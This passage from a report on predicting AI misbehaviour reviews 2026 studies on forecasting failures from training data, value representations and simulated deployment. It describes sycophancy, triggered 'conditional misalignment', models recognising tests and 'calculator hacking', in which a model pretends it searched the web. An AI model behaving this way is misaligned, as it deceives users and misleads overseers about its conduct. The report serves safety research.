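| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four extra signals | 0.79 |
| A formula that combines the same four signals | 0.80 |

The formula, a logistic regression, has the form

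log-odds of the failure = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b

where α is how often this failure appeared in earlier training runs, and b is how often the model chose the bad answers before training. A language model reads the data and rates γ, how coherently the data pushes towards this failure. B is the highest such rating across all 16 failures, so it measures whether the data is corrupting in general. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights, w, to earlier outcomes. The forecasts depend heavily on B, which suggests that the formula is better at recognising bad data than at telling which failure will follow.

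GPT-5.6 Sol was near chance on these questions when prompted directly, although it did well in Ye's study, where it had to pick the most likely of eight behaviours, knowing that at least one would appear. Here it had to judge whether a particular failure would appear at all, and whether the effect would be large enough to count.

An AUROC of 0.80 is well above chance but would still leave a company with many errors. On a version of the test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, the formula was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate for both answers, and a company asks 100 questions of which 22 have the answer yes, meaning a failure, the formula will catch about 15 failures, miss seven and raise about 24 false alarms. That could be good enough for choosing which datasets to inspect, but not for deciding which are safe.

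The forecasts also predict answers to multiple-choice questions, which may differ from what a model does in conversation. When the team used the signals to filter 1,000 ordinary training conversations, four models trained on what remained picked fewer bad answers than models trained on everything. The team tested only GPT-4.1 in open-ended conversations. Its misalignment rose by 0.09 points with filtering and 0.13 without, and the margins of error overlapped.

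This study used only supervised fine-tuning on small datasets, whereas reward signals contributed to both the goblins and the sycophantic update of April 2025. A forecaster that reads example answers may fail to predict which answers a reward signal will reinforce if the model has not yet written them.

### Predictions from inside the model

Training a model to have one good quality can also change its other qualities. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied 66 values from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. They trained models on 49 of the values, one at a time, then measured how often each model's choices favoured each of the 66.

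If a is the score for a value before training and a′ the higher score afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 gives G = 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the gap between 0.6 and 1. For a fall, the team divided the change by the starting value, a, instead.

The team then tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between the written descriptions had almost no predictive value, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it acted on each value did much better, at 0.45. The highest possible correlation for this kind of method was about 0.89, because value A is as similar to B as B is to A, while training on A can affect B differently than training on B affects A. The internal measure therefore predicts some side effects but misses most of them. People who compare the descriptions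 may also be poor at predicting which values will change together.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made more accurate predictions for a different kind of training, which uses pairs of answers labelled as better and worse. They identified which internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as refusal) were more active in the better answers, and expected training to strengthen them. Across groups of features, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what changed (R² = 0.9). For changes confined to particular kinds of prompt, they accounted for 58%.

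These results look far better than Liu's, but the task was easier because Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes on prompts from the training dataset. They therefore mostly predicted how well the model would learn from that data, not how far the changes would extend to other prompts. The method was still useful because it showed that a widely used public dataset rewarded compliance with some unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less likely to refuse harmful ones.

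The team could not always prevent the faults it predicted. It predicted four failures on specific kinds of prompt, including invented web links and sycophancy toward people with speculative physics theories. Changes to the training reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Sycophancy was especially hard to reduce because the model was already sycophantic before this stage, and stronger measures against it damaged the model's general ability instead.

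*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tests another internal method on data screened to look unrelated to the bias it induces, such as a bias about New York City. Chen and colleagues average the model's internal representations of the data, then feed that average into the model before it is trained on that data to see what changes. Outsiders can't do this with a model whose parameters are secret, but its owner can. A company therefore has better tools for predicting side effects than the public does, and those tools don't require anyone to read a transcript.

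### What companies learn from repairs

Repairing one failure can help a company foresee others. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, so a later model with the same fault should be less likely to launch. Records of past failures also improve forecasts directly. Chen's formula used weights fitted to earlier training runs, and its accuracy rose steeply with the first examples before levelling off at about 1,000 examples.

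OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a more recent example. During limited internal use, a model built to work for long periods misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and reported that better performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It gave no figures, and it also improved monitoring and added training at the same time, so the tests may explain only part of the improvement. OpenAI also concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

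Tracing a cause can also improve the next model, as when Anthropic removed the business training that had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the next model was somewhat less resistant to prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. He thought this was probably a side effect of removing the training.

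### Whether tests of old failures predict new ones

A test built from past failures should at least show whether the next model will fail in the same way more or less often. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) checked this at OpenAI by comparing two kinds of forecast. Both were made from an already trained model, so neither predicted the effects of training in advance. One used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other used a broad sample of real conversations. The new model wrote the next answer in each conversation, and another model checked those answers for misbehaviour.

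The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content, such as hate and extremism, across three model changes. In 13 cases, the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulated conversations predicted the right direction in 12 of these cases, and the prompts from old failures did so in seven. Three of the old prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they produced a failure rate of 0.0% every time and so predicted no change. They were right in seven of the ten cases where they did predict a direction.

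Williams and colleagues also used the simulation to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but on average the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. The team blames most of its largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real service, and engineers may be able to remove those differences.

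Calculator hacking was also known to OpenAI before its rate more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found that a simulation would have exposed it before that model's release.

### Whether known failures return

The same measurements show how often known failures occurred in successive models. The rates below are cases per 100,000 answers in real use.

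| Kind of failure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The lower two rates fell with every model, as we would expect if a company learns from its failures. The upper two fell once and then rose above their earlier peaks. Some of this may come from changes in what users asked, since rates often varied as much during one model's release as between models. But in the simulation, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were tested on conversations from the same period, and hateful content also rose, from 14.3 to 25.1. The rates don't show which failures OpenAI had tried to repair between models, so a rise doesn't prove that a repair failed.

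Sycophancy was not among the 20 categories, so the closest evidence concerns emotional reliance, meaning that a chatbot encourages harmful dependence on itself. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that it was researching this problem but had not yet made it part of its launch process. By 2026 the company was measuring it. The simulation predicted a slight fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the rate rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 answers.

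Known failures can also return because companies train models in overlapping periods. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins too late to keep them out of GPT-5.5.

### Faults that a repair can hide

Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained until it passes the tests that exposed its failures may learn to pass them without losing the underlying fault. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar problem with three proposed remedies for emergent misalignment.

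The first remedy is to mix the flawed data with good data. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the team asked the same questions and told the model to format its answers as Python code, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned, even with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

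The trigger can look harmless. Another model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The second remedy is to train on good data afterwards. Models first trained on insecure code still misbehaved when prompts contained hints of code, even after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. Later prompts similar in form to that instruction could bring the behaviour back, even when they meant the opposite.

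Dubiński and colleagues also used deliberately bad data. The remedies were useful, since they often stopped the misbehaviour on ordinary questions and made it less common even when the trigger was present. But a company that repeated the questions that first exposed the fault would wrongly conclude that it was gone.

Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already affected some alignment evaluation results. A model could therefore pass a test built from an old incident and still misbehave with users.

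Simulations based on real conversations reduce this problem, and they include contexts nobody thought to test, such as fishing trips. Their size still limits which failures they can reveal. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.
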